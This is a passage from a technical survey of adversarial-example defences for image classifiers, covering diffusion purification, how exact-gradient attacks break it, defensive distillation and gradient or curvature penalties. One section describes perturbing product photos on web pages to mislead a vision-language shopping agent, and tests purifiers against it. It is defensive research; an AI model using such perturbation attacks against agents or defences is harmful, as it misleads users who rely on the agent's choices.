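The defences in this section assume that the attacker alters the image before $g$ cleans it. Many systems compress images to save storage or bandwidth, and someone with access to the system might alter an image after compression. Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*. They compressed each image, attacked the compressed version and passed the result directly to the classifier. The attacker does not need BPDA here, because no non-differentiable step comes after the perturbation.

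Compression made the classifier easier to attack. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, FGSM reduced accuracy to 23.4% on ordinary images and to 8.5% on images compressed with JPEG before the attack. On CIFAR-10 the difference was smaller (18.72% without compression and 13.14% with it), and PGD reduced accuracy to zero either way. Evans and colleagues explain that compression discards some of the detail that supports the correct class, so the image starts closer to a decision boundary and a smaller change can push it across. When compression follows the attack, the same loss of detail can remove part of the perturbation.

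The explanation is plausible, but the evidence has gaps. Evans and colleagues say that the budgets were identical, yet the settings they list differ between the two kinds of attack, so the size of the effect is uncertain. They also did not retrain the networks on compressed images, although retraining had made a large difference in the experiments by Guo and colleagues. The mathematical argument by Evans and colleagues also has an inequality the wrong way round. Dividing the margin by a Lipschitz constant gives a distance within which the answer cannot change, and the true safe distance may be larger. They present the calculated distance as an upper limit, which would not follow even if compression reduced every margin.

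## Removing perturbations with diffusion models

Around 2021, diffusion models overtook GANs in image quality, and researchers began to use them as purifiers. Such a model generates images by removing noise in small steps. Its training mixes each photograph $x$ with random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon .$$

As time $t$ goes from 0 to 1, $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 to nearly 0, and the image goes from intact to almost pure noise. The network learns to estimate the noise at every stage in between.

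A diffusion purifier adds only part of the noise used in the full diffusion process, then removes it. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which applies this process to each incoming image.

1. Add noise to the image up to a chosen time $t$.
2. Remove the noise with the diffusion model, step by step, until $t$ is back at 0.
3. Classify the result with an ordinary classifier.

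On CIFAR-10, DiffPure uses $t=0.1$, which takes about 100 denoising steps. It draws new noise on every run, so the same image comes out slightly different each time.

Neither the diffusion model nor the classifier trains on adversarial examples, so the defence isn't tied to one kind of perturbation. In the original tests with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, DiffPure had 70.0% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, compared with 49.0% for a network adversarially trained on ℓ∞ perturbations. The figures were 70.9% and 19.2% at an ℓ2 budget of 1, and 55.0% and 4.8% against an attack that slightly bends the image. DiffPure's figures come from an attack that later turned out to be weak.

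### How much noise to add

With too little noise, the perturbation survives. With too much, the object disappears and the diffusion model draws a plausible picture of something else.

In theory, adding noise helps because it makes clean and attacked images harder to tell apart. Let $p_t$ be the distribution of clean images after noising to time $t$, and $q_t$ that of attacked images. Nie and colleagues proved that the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)$ falls as $t$ grows, unless the two distributions are already identical. It falls because both kinds of image go through the same random process, which can only destroy information about whether an image was attacked.

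The theorem does not establish that the difference is small at the $t$ a defender uses. At $t=0.1$, the noise in each colour value has a standard deviation about five times the size of an 8/255 perturbation, but it hardly masks an aligned perturbation, because random changes mostly cancel while aligned ones add up. In the linear classifier with 3,072 inputs, the perturbation still shifts the score by about 1.8 after noising, while the noise typically shifts it by only about 0.18. Most of the removal therefore has to happen during denoising.

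A second theorem limits how far the purified image $\hat x$ can end up from the clean original $x$. With high probability,

$$\|\hat x-x\|_2\le\|\delta\|_2+C_1\sqrt{e^{2\gamma(t)}-1}+C_2\,\gamma(t),$$

where δ is the attacker's change, $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants and $\gamma(t)$ grows with $t$. The bound is lowest at $t=0$, where there is no purification at all. It therefore explains the harm that noise does, but not the benefit.

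Nie and colleagues found that clean accuracy fell steadily as the diffusion time $t$ increased, while robust accuracy first rose and then fell. *ADBM* (2024) reports that, under a stronger attack, raising $t$ from 0.10 to 0.15 increased DiffPure's robust accuracy from 42.16% to 49.02% and reduced its clean accuracy from 92.38% to 87.89%. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that robust accuracy peaked at about $t=0.2$, so the original choice of $t$ was probably too low.

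### Gradients through a hundred steps

A white-box attack on DiffPure needs the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the original input, and this gradient has to pass through every denoising step. Software normally computes it by keeping all the network's intermediate values in memory. Each denoising step runs a large network in full, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. Lee and Kim could fit only 20 steps on a GPU with 40 GB of memory.

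Earlier work on purification often used BPDA to avoid the problem, treating the purifier as if it left the image unchanged. This approximation works well against JPEG compression and simple filters. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that diffusion models change unaltered images much more than those purifiers do, so the approximation is poor for them. In Lee and Kim's tests, DiffPure kept 81.45% accuracy under BPDA.

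Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method instead. It treats denoising as a continuous process and solves a second equation backwards through it, which recovers the gradient without storing the intermediate values. The gradient would be exact with infinitely small steps, but errors build up at realistic step sizes. Under AutoAttack with these gradients, DiffPure had 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, about five points more than the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture without extra data.

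Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with a shortened process that removes the same amount of noise in a few large steps instead of many small ones. An attacker can differentiate exactly through this process, and the resulting adversarial examples also work against the full defence. Under PGD with gradients averaged over 20 random runs, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with the adjoint method and 46.84% with the shortened process. GDMP, a similar defence that steers the denoising towards the input image, fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06% with the shortened process. The steering preserved the object but also helped rebuild the perturbation. Removing it lowered GDMP's clean accuracy from 89.96% to 87.70% but raised its robust accuracy to 38.44%.

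They also found that AutoAttack is a poor test for these defences. With the same shortened process, AutoAttack left DiffPure with 63.60% robust accuracy, almost 17 points above the PGD result. Researchers have partly adjusted their tests. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) tests its purifier with 200 PGD steps, exact gradients and an average over 20 runs, and uses AutoAttack only for comparison with adversarial training.

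### Exact gradients by recomputation

*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) computed the exact gradient with checkpointing, a four-step method that uses less memory but takes more time.

1. Purify the image as usual, saving only the partly denoised image and the random noise at each step.
2. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the purified image.
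3. Load the last saved image, repeat that one denoising step with the same noise, and carry the gradient back through it.
4. Discard the intermediate values and do the same for the step before, until the gradient reaches the input.

The saved images are tiny compared with the network's intermediate values, so GPU memory use stays constant. Repeating the steps roughly doubles the computing time. One CIFAR-10 experiment against DiffPure took nine days on a workstation with three small GPUs.

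Du and colleagues attacked 510 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 with AutoAttack's version of PGD. The table compares their result with earlier ones for the same classifier architecture. "Copies" is the number of purified versions of each attacked image that the classifier scored. With 50 copies, their scores are averaged.

| Test of DiffPure | Gradients | Copies | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint method | 1 | 70.64% |
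| Lee and Kim | Shortened process | 1 | 46.84% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | 1 | 45.69% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | 50 | 42.75% |

The attack using the shortened process had already caused most of the drop. When Du and colleagues ran that attack themselves, it left DiffPure at 50.59% with 50 copies, so exact gradients lowered accuracy by about eight more points in their set-up. With 510 images, the margin of error is about four points either way.

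The difference was larger on ImageNet. At 4/255 with a ResNet-50 classifier, DiffPure had 22% robust accuracy, compared with 40.93% in the original paper. The 22% figure comes from only 100 images, so its margin of error is about eight points. With a larger classifier, WideResNet-50-2, DiffPure had 34% robust accuracy.

Others had already applied checkpointing to diffusion purifiers, but their programs contained errors. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) lists several. In one, rounding made the network use slightly different diffusion times in the forward and backward passes. Other tests averaged the gradient over too few random runs. *DiffBreak* also examines MimicDiffusion, which starts from pure noise and uses the input only to steer the denoising. Because the steering is based on a gradient, an attacker needs second derivatives, which standard software leaves out unless the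 user asks for them. The MimicDiffusion paper reported 92.67% robust accuracy. With the second derivatives included, this fell to 25.78% when the classifier took a majority vote over 128 purified copies.

### Purification with an energy model

Second derivatives also matter for an older kind of purifier. An energy-based model is a network that gives each image a single number $U(x)$, its energy, which is low for natural images and high for others. The defence repeatedly moves the image towards lower energy while adding noise $z$:

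$$x_{k+1}=x_k-\tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla U(x_k)+\eta z_k .$$

The defence Du and colleagues tested repeats this step 1,500 times. Its original evaluation, which used BPDA, gave 54.90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Exact gradients alone would not have helped here. Differentiating one step gives $I-\tfrac{\eta^2}{2}H$, where $I$ is the identity and $H$ contains the second derivatives of $U$. The original network used leaky ReLU units, which are piecewise linear, so $H$ is zero almost everywhere. Each step therefore passes the gradient back unchanged, as BPDA assumes. This gradient is correct for infinitely small changes but of little use to an attacker, another case of gradient masking.

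Du and colleagues therefore retrained the same design with smooth units. This version had 85.69% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 49.80% under BPDA but 6.08% when the attack used the exact gradient. This is strong evidence against the design, although they did not break the original network.

### Scoring a defence that answers at random

DiffPure may classify an attacked image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so its robust accuracy depends on how the tester scores repeated runs. Suppose the tester makes 11 purified copies of an image, and each has the same fixed chance of being classified correctly.

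| Chance per copy | One copy correct | Majority of 11 correct | All 11 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 98.8% | 8.6% |
| 40% | 40% | 24.7% | 0.004% |

When the classifier sees one purified copy of each image, its expected accuracy is the average chance, over all images, that a copy is classified correctly. Taking a vote over many copies moves accuracy towards the share of images for which that chance is above one half, so voting can raise or lower accuracy. Averaging over 50 copies lowered DiffPure's accuracy in the ℓ∞ test by Du and colleagues, but raised it from 70.00% to 77.65% in an ℓ2 test with a budget of 0.5.

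More copies also make the result more repeatable. Du and colleagues ran three trials on the same 60 images. With one copy the scores were 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33%, and with 50 copies they were 55.00%, 56.67% and 58.33%.

The strictest count treats an attack as successful if any copy fails. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that judging a single copy understates the risk, because an attacker can submit the same input again. With ten copies and a larger classifier, Kassis and colleagues measured 17.19% robust accuracy for DiffPure on this count and 39.45% by majority vote. The 17.19% is the relevant figure for a spam filter that lets senders try repeatedly. It says little about a system that takes a vote, although voting multiplies the computation. (Some certified defences also combine a denoiser with a vote, over far more noisy copies, to obtain a guarantee.)

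*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) says the right way to treat randomness is still debated. It cites another re-test that put DiffPure at 45.83%. Results since 2023 from tests that use one copy or a vote are fairly consistent, mostly between 39% and 50%.

### Where the remaining robustness comes from

Attacks with exact gradients left DiffPure with some accuracy, unlike many of the defences that Athalye and colleagues attacked. Kassis and colleagues reject the explanation that the diffusion model turns attacked images back into natural ones, because the denoiser is a differentiable network. An attacker can follow the gradient through it to find an input that it turns into an image of the wrong class. Kassis and colleagues present this as a theorem, but it mostly restates that the gradient of the whole system includes the gradient through the denoiser.

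*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) instead attributes the robustness mainly to randomness. One perturbation has to work for many noise draws, which is harder than fooling a fixed function. Nie and colleagues seemed to find strong support for this when they removed the randomness from the denoising steps, leaving only the noise added at the start, and robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. But in Lee and Kim's tests, random denoising was only about eight points better than deterministic denoising at $t=0.1$, and the two were about equal at $t=0.2$. Much of the original gap probably arose because the adjoint attack did badly against random steps.

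Kassis and colleagues built an attack that survives the randomness of purification by using smooth changes spread over neighbouring pixels, which a denoiser is more likely to keep as part of the picture. They limited the changes with LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, instead of an ℓ∞ budget. Even with a majority vote, DiffPure kept only about 3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and none on ImageNet. An adversarially trained network kept 0.78% on CIFAR-10, so the attack gives no reason to prefer adversarial training. *TARO* (2026) proposes a purifier that is substantially more accurate under this attack, which reduced a variant of DiffPure to 0.0% accuracy.

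Adversarial training gives higher robust accuracy than diffusion purification within the usual ℓ∞ budget. Lee and Kim measured 66.01% under PGD for an adversarially trained network with the same architecture as DiffPure's classifier. Putting a purifier in front of one adversarially trained network lowered its robust accuracy from 69.03% to 58.24%, although Nie and colleagues had reported that combining the two defences would help. DiffPure does keep more clean accuracy, 93.33% on CIFAR-10 when it averages 50 copies.

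### Newer designs

Lee and Kim proposed purifying the image eight times, with little noise in the early rounds and more in the later ones. This raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 46.84% to 55.82%. *Keep It Real* points out that Lee and Kim did not design an attack against the new defence and tested it only with the one that had broken the old defence.

*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta et al., 2026) adds much more noise than DiffPure and then stops the image from drifting too far. During the early denoising steps, it pulls the image, with decreasing strength, towards a target, which is the input plus a random offset of limited length. The offset is meant to keep the result away from the attacked image, while its limited length keeps the object recognisable. However, a random direction in an image of 256×256 pixels is almost always nearly perpendicular to the perturbation, so the target still contains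 the full perturbation and any removal has to come from the denoising.

On ImageNet at 4/255, NADD reached 44.23% under AutoAttack and took 1.08 seconds per image, compared with 46.98 seconds for Lee and Kim's eight rounds. The best adversarially trained ImageNet model on RobustBench has 62.12%, although Nguyen and colleagues call NADD's result a record for both purification and adversarial training. NADD's result also isn't comparable with the 22% that Du and colleagues measured for DiffPure, because AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of randomised defences. A stricter comparison should be feasible, because NADD needs fewer than 38 denoising steps, few enough for an attacker to compute exact gradients directly.

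### Realistic reconstructions

A diffusion model removes detail and generates plausible replacements. Some image compressors do the same, and they are easier to study because many are fast and deterministic. *Keep It Real* tests learned compressors as purifiers. They are trained to balance file size, distortion (how far the result is from the original) and realism (how closely the results as a group resemble natural images). A realistic compressor may replace the leaves of a tree with different but believable ones.

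The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet under the strongest attack found for each compressor. Two of the compressors, MRIC and CRDR, have a realism setting, so their realism can be varied without changing the rest of the network. HiFiC is related to Hyperprior but produces more realistic images.

| Compressor | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 4/255 | Low realism, 8/255 | High realism, 8/255 |
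|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRIC | 26.68% | 39.00% | 12.20% | 21.10% |
| CRDR | 16.30% | 34.50% | 8.60% | 21.18% |
| Hyperprior / HiFiC | 0.98% | 11.83% | 0.02% | 6.65% |
| JPEG | 5.19% | – | 0.24% | – |

Some attacks used exact gradients through the compressor, while others used BPDA, either alone or with a separate network trained to imitate the compressor. Another attack tried to make the compressor distort the image as much as possible. *Keep It Real* concludes that gradient masking does not explain the advantage of realism. It suggests that realistic reconstructions stay within the classifier's training distribution, and that detail generated by the compressor covers the perturbation.

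The effect of realism is consistent, but the accuracy figures are probably too high. Most of the attacks used only ten PGD steps, whereas Du and colleagues used 50 on ImageNet, and MRIC was tested only against the exact-gradient attack. A purified image can also look realistic but show the wrong thing. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* suggests that purifiers seldom restore the original image and more often smooth the perturbation into a consistent change.

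### Purifying what an AI agent reads

Most tests of purifiers use small photographs of one object. An AI agent that shops or browses for its user reads whole web pages, and anyone who supplies a picture for a page can perturb that picture. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested purifiers on the input to an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that reads images and text. The agent had to pick the requested product from five on a web page. The attacker altered the photo of a wrong product by up to 64/255, which is visible but leaves the product recognisable.

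Purifiers usually shrink the input to the resolution of the diffusion model, which is harmless for a photo of a dog but destroys small text. On questions about text in photographs, shrinking to 256×256 pixels reduced clean accuracy by 35.7 percentage points. The same purifier reduced it by only 4.0 points when it worked on overlapping tiles at full resolution and took a vote over 20 copies.

The purifier, a fast version of Divide-and-Conquer, adds more noise to the regions the model attends to and uses only four denoising steps. With it, the agent chose correctly on 85.0% of pages with perturbations designed to survive compression and rescaling. With JPEG compression, reduced colour depth or added noise instead, at settings that lowered accuracy on unperturbed pages no more than the purifier did, the agent chose correctly on at most 40.0%. In these tests the attacker knew the agent's model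 but not the defence.

Lin and colleagues then let the attacker optimise through the defence. The table gives accuracy on 60 pages, using the worst perturbation for each page from a larger set.

| Defence | Clean accuracy lost | Attacker unaware of the defence | Attacker aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide-and-Conquer, four steps | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| The same with more noise | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |
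| Diffusion with one fixed noise level | 4.0 points | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| JPEG | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Random noise only | 3.4 points | 39.6% | 12.1% |

Choosing the noise level separately for each image did not help. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) introduced SSNI, which estimates the level from the image. On the web pages, SSNI kept 56.7% accuracy against an attacker unaware of the defence, while a fixed level with the same clean accuracy kept 75.0%. SSNI barely distinguished the smooth perturbations from ordinary content, so it added hardly any more noise than it would to a clean photo.

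The results for the aware attacker are upper estimates and may be well above the true values. The attack averaged its gradient over only two noise draws per step, compared with 20 in the tests by Du and colleagues. This gradient becomes less reliable as the noise increases, so part of the 80.8% may reflect a weak attack rather than a stronger defence.

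## Enforcing smoothness by penalising gradients and curvature

Unlike a cleaning step, smoothness enforcement tries to make the classifier itself less sensitive to perturbations. The simplest way to do this is to add a penalty to the training loss. If the loss changes slowly around a correctly classified image, a small perturbation cannot raise the loss enough to cause an error.

### The first-order link to adversarial training

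Close to a training image $x$, the loss is roughly its value at $x$ plus a linear term. Writing $g$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input,

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\sum_i g_i\delta_i .$$

For this linear approximation, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation is the FGSM step, which adds $\varepsilon|g_i|$ to the loss for each value. Summing over all values gives

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\varepsilon\|g\|_1 .$$

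Minimising the right-hand side therefore approximates adversarial training without generating adversarial examples. FGSM training computes the loss at the end of the FGSM step, while the gradient penalty estimates that loss from the gradient at the original input. For an ℓ2 budget, the same argument gives a penalty of $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$.

The extrapolation can be inaccurate even for the linear classifier with 3,072 inputs. For the image with a margin of 1.5, the formula predicts a loss of 0.55 after an attack at 8/255, but the true loss is 0.93. The formula underestimates the loss because the logistic loss gets steeper as the margin shrinks.

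A deep network can bend much more. Suppose that the loss along one direction is

$$\ell(\delta)=0.1+0.2\,\delta+2\,\delta^2,$$

and that a two-class model makes a mistake once the loss exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69. The straight-line approximation puts the first mistake at δ ≈ 2.97, but the real loss gets there at δ ≈ 0.50. Removing the slope entirely would move the mistake only to 0.54. Halving the curvature and leaving the slope alone would move it to 0.68. Here a perfect gradient penalty would achieve almost nothing.

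### Double backpropagation and related penalties

Drucker and LeCun introduced input-gradient penalties in 1992, as a way to improve accuracy on new data. They called the method double backpropagation, because one backward pass computes the input gradient and a second pass works out how the weights affect it. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested it as a defence, using the objective

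$$L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,\|\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y)\|_2^2 .$$

They trained small networks on MNIST, SVHN (house numbers) and notMNIST. The penalised networks held up well against FGSM examples made on other networks, and generally did better than the adversarially trained networks when perturbations exceeded 0.3, the size used in adversarial training. But they seemed vulnerable to white-box attacks, and adversarial examples made on them fooled all the other networks too. On SVHN, combining the penalty with adversarial training gave the best white-box results.

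A Jacobian penalty acts on the model's outputs instead of its loss. The Jacobian $J$ contains the gradient of every class score $s_k$ with respect to every input value, and a common penalty is the sum of the squares of its entries, $\sum_k\|\nabla_x s_k\|_2^2$. The difference from a loss-gradient penalty matters because, with cross-entropy,

$$\nabla_xL=J^{\top}(p-y),$$

where $p$ holds the model's probabilities and $y$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. When the model gives the true class a probability close to 1, $p-y$ is close to zero and the loss gradient almost disappears, however steep the scores are. A Jacobian penalty on the scores removes this loophole at the training points, but computing it exactly takes one backward pass per class.

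Adversarial training also seems to shrink the Jacobian. In *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks*, Qian and Wegman (2018) measured the Jacobian's average norm on MNIST for two networks whose design limits every layer. The average was 1.05 without adversarial training and 0.83 with it.

Virtual adversarial training, by Miyato and colleagues, penalises the largest KL divergence between the model's predictions for an image and for any perturbed version within a small ℓ2 distance. TRADES later used the same kind of term. Because the penalty needs no label, it also works on unlabelled images. The divergence has zero slope at the clean image, so a first-order approximation gives no direction for the perturbation, and the method estimates the direction of greatest curvature instead. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural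 Networks*, note that Miyato and colleagues used this penalty to improve ordinary accuracy and reported no results on crafting adversarial examples.

### Defensive distillation

Papernot and colleagues considered double backpropagation inadequate because it constrains the model only very near the training examples. They also thought it too expensive. Their alternative adapts distillation, a technique for training a small network to imitate a large one. It relies on a temperature $T$ in the softmax, the function that turns class scores into probabilities:

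$$p_i=\frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}} .$$

A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Defensive distillation has four steps.

1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as $T=100$.
2. Run it on the training images and record its probabilities as "soft labels". A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
3. Train a second network, with the same architecture and temperature, on the soft labels.
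4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

Soft labels were meant to discourage overconfidence and produce a smoother function. Papernot and colleagues tested the defence with an attack that makes large changes to a few input values, at most 112 per image, and aimed it at each of the nine wrong classes in turn. They reported that at $T=100$, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points, and the gradients that the attack relied on shrank by factors of up to $10^{30}$. A follow-up, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016), reported that the method also mitigated FGSM.

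Papernot and colleagues' explanation was flawed. If the scores stay fixed, the derivatives of the probabilities shrink as $T$ grows. They supposed that training would store this lower sensitivity in the weights, so that it would remain when $T$ was set back to 1, but said that this needed further formal analysis.

But training changes the scores too. With two classes, an ordinary network gives the right class a probability of 98.2% when its score is 4 higher than the other. A network trained at $T=100$ needs a lead of 400 to produce the same probability. When the defender then sets $T$ to 1, the wrong class gets a probability of $e^{-400}$, or about $10^{-174}$. The computer rounds both this probability and the loss gradient to zero. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the two scores are equal, so multiplying both scores by 100 does not move it.

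Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, confirmed that this happens in practice. The absolute scores added up to 5.8 on average for their ordinary MNIST network and 482 for the network distilled at $T=100$. They divided the scores by $T$ before computing gradients and made two other small changes to the original attack. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of images against the distilled network, changing 36.4 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels.

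A month later, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced the CW attack, which works with the scores instead of the probabilities. It succeeded on every image against distilled networks on both data sets. With randomly chosen target classes, the average ℓ2 length of the change was 2.2 on MNIST, compared with 1.76 for an ordinary network, and 0.60 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.33. The near doubling on CIFAR-10 suggests that the distilled network may have been slightly harder to fool, but the changes were still very small.

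The clearest evidence comes from varying the temperature. As it rose from $T=1$ to $T=100$ on MNIST, the older attack failed more often, but the distance to the adversarial examples found by the new attack was almost uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05). Raising the temperature therefore disabled the older attack without moving the adversarial examples farther from the original inputs. FGSM kept failing even after Carlini and Wagner rescaled the scores, which remained unexplained.

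Ross and Doshi-Velez observed the same effect. On MNIST and notMNIST, FGSM usually left images unchanged when attacking the distilled network, because the network's gradient had vanished. When the perturbations came from a different network, the distilled networks generally did no better than undefended ones, and often did worse. According to *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022), some of the inventors later revised the method, adding a measure of uncertainty and an extra class for adversarial inputs.

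The loss can therefore be flat at the data points even when there are adversarial examples close by. This sometimes happens in ordinary networks too. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, attacked a normally trained ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet images. After ten-step PGD, the network still classified 0.25% of them correctly. On those images the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient averaged 0.03, compared with about 3,000 where PGD succeeded. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to zero, so the tiny gradients had stopped PGD without making the images safe.

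### Penalising curvature

In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) first measured how adversarial training changes the curvature of the loss. They used the Hessian $H$, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the input, whose eigenvalues give the curvature in different directions. For an ordinary network, a few of these eigenvalues are very large. A few epochs of adversarial training reduced them sharply.

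The straighter loss also made simple attacks almost as effective as complicated ones. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, the adversarially fine-tuned network had 61.0% accuracy under FGSM and 56.9% under 20-step PGD. The original network had 38.0% and 0.2%.

To connect curvature with robustness, they approximated the loss by a quadratic. Let $c$ be the amount by which the loss must rise to cause an error, and ν the largest eigenvalue of $H$. The smallest successful change $r^*$ then satisfies

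$$\|r^*\|_2\ \ge\ \frac{\|g\|_2}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|_2^2}}-1\right).$$

In the one-dimensional example, $g=0.2$, $\nu=4$ and $c\approx0.59$, so the bound equals the 0.50 found above. With the gradient fixed, the bound falls as curvature rises.

Their method, CURE, penalises curvature directly. Penalising the whole Hessian would be too slow, so CURE measures how much the gradient changes over a short step:

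$$\|\nabla_x L(x+hz)-\nabla_x L(x)\|_2^2 .$$

Here $h$ is the length of the step and $z$ points in the FGSM direction. Using a single direction is reasonable because the gradient tends to line up with the direction of greatest curvature. The average cosine between them was 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied CURE to normally trained networks for 20 epochs and attacked them with 20-step PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

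| Network and test | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean images | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, PGD | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10, clean images | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet-28-10, PGD | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

They describe this as on par with adversarial training, which is generous given gaps of 4.4 and 7.4 points. But the robustness was not simply gradient masking, since the larger network still had 41.1% accuracy against PGD with 100 steps and 44.5% against SPSA, an attack that uses no gradients. Reducing curvature therefore accounts for much of what adversarial training achieves, though probably not all of it.

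This seems to contradict Goodfellow and colleagues, who blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear, but the two accounts are compatible because a steep slope and high curvature can each make a network vulnerable. A network whose loss is linear is still vulnerable if the slope is steep, as the linear classifier shows. Reducing curvature helps when the slope at the image is already small and curvature causes most of the vulnerability.

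### Penalising departures from a straight line

Curvature at one point, or over one short step, may still miss what happens further out. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured the largest gap between the loss and its straight-line approximation anywhere within the budget:

$$\gamma=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla_xL(x)\big| .$$

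It follows directly that no allowed change can alter the loss by more than $|\delta\cdot\nabla_xL(x)|+\gamma$. In the one-dimensional example with a budget of 0.5, the slope contributes 0.1 and γ is 0.5. Together they account for the full rise in the loss, from 0.1 to 0.7. Local linearity regularisation, or LLR, adds both terms to the training loss:

$$L(x)+\lambda\gamma+\mu\,\big|\delta^*\cdot\nabla_xL(x)\big| ,$$

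where δ* is the perturbation at which the straight line fits worst. Finding δ* takes an inner search, as in adversarial training, but a shorter one is enough.

In a small CIFAR-10 experiment by Qin and colleagues, adversarial training with one or two PGD steps produced networks with a γ of around 10 and no robustness under their strongest attack. With four or more steps, γ fell to around 0.1 and robust accuracy rose to about 46%. LLR, which penalises γ, reached 44.50% with only two steps. When standard adversarial training uses so few steps, the training attack can fail because the loss is jagged, even though the network isn't robust. LLR penalises that jaggedness.

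They then compared several methods on one architecture, a WideResNet-40-8, at 8/255. The strongest attack, called Multi-Targeted, aims at every wrong class in turn.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Weak attack | Strong attack | Multi-Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.27% | 57.94% | 55.26% | 49.79% |
| CURE | 84.45% | 49.41% | 47.69% | 45.51% |
| TRADES | 88.11% | 53.03% | 51.65% | 50.53% |
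| LLR | 86.28% | 56.44% | 54.95% | 52.81% |

Adversarial training ranks first under the weaker attacks but third under the strongest, so the ranking depends on the strength of the attack. LLR lost only about two points between the last two columns. However, its lead is smaller than it appears in the table, because the published TRADES network, which has a different architecture, scored 52.58% under the same attack.

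On ImageNet at 4/255, LLR had 47.0% robust accuracy and adversarial training had 39.7%. These figures come from 1,000 images and omit the Multi-Targeted attack, which was too slow to run against 1,000 classes. LLR used two steps of inner search instead of 30, and training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same 128 processors. At 16/255, both methods had robust accuracy of about 6%, but LLR's clean accuracy was 51.2%, against 64.1% for adversarial training.

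### Gradient penalties on ImageNet

Penalties that use only unaltered images generally performed poorly on large photographs, but Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019), in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, reported an ImageNet score 2.4 times the previous best, using a penalty inspired by the Lipschitz constant alongside other changes. Their score was the area under the curve of accuracy against attack size, which gives more weight to robustness against large changes. On CIFAR-10, their network had 68.4% clean accuracy, compared with 90.9% for an adversarially trained network, and it was the more accurate of the two only when the ℓ2 length of the change exceeded about 0.7, which is beyond the conventional limit of 0.5.

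Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues returned to the plain ℓ1 gradient penalty and applied it to a Swin Transformer, a more recent kind of image network. Their objective is nearly the same as the first-order formula, with weights of 0.8 on the loss and 1.2 on the penalty. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet. All the networks started from ordinary pretraining, and adversarial training used three PGD steps at 4/255.

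| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Time per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.75 s |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 s |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 s |

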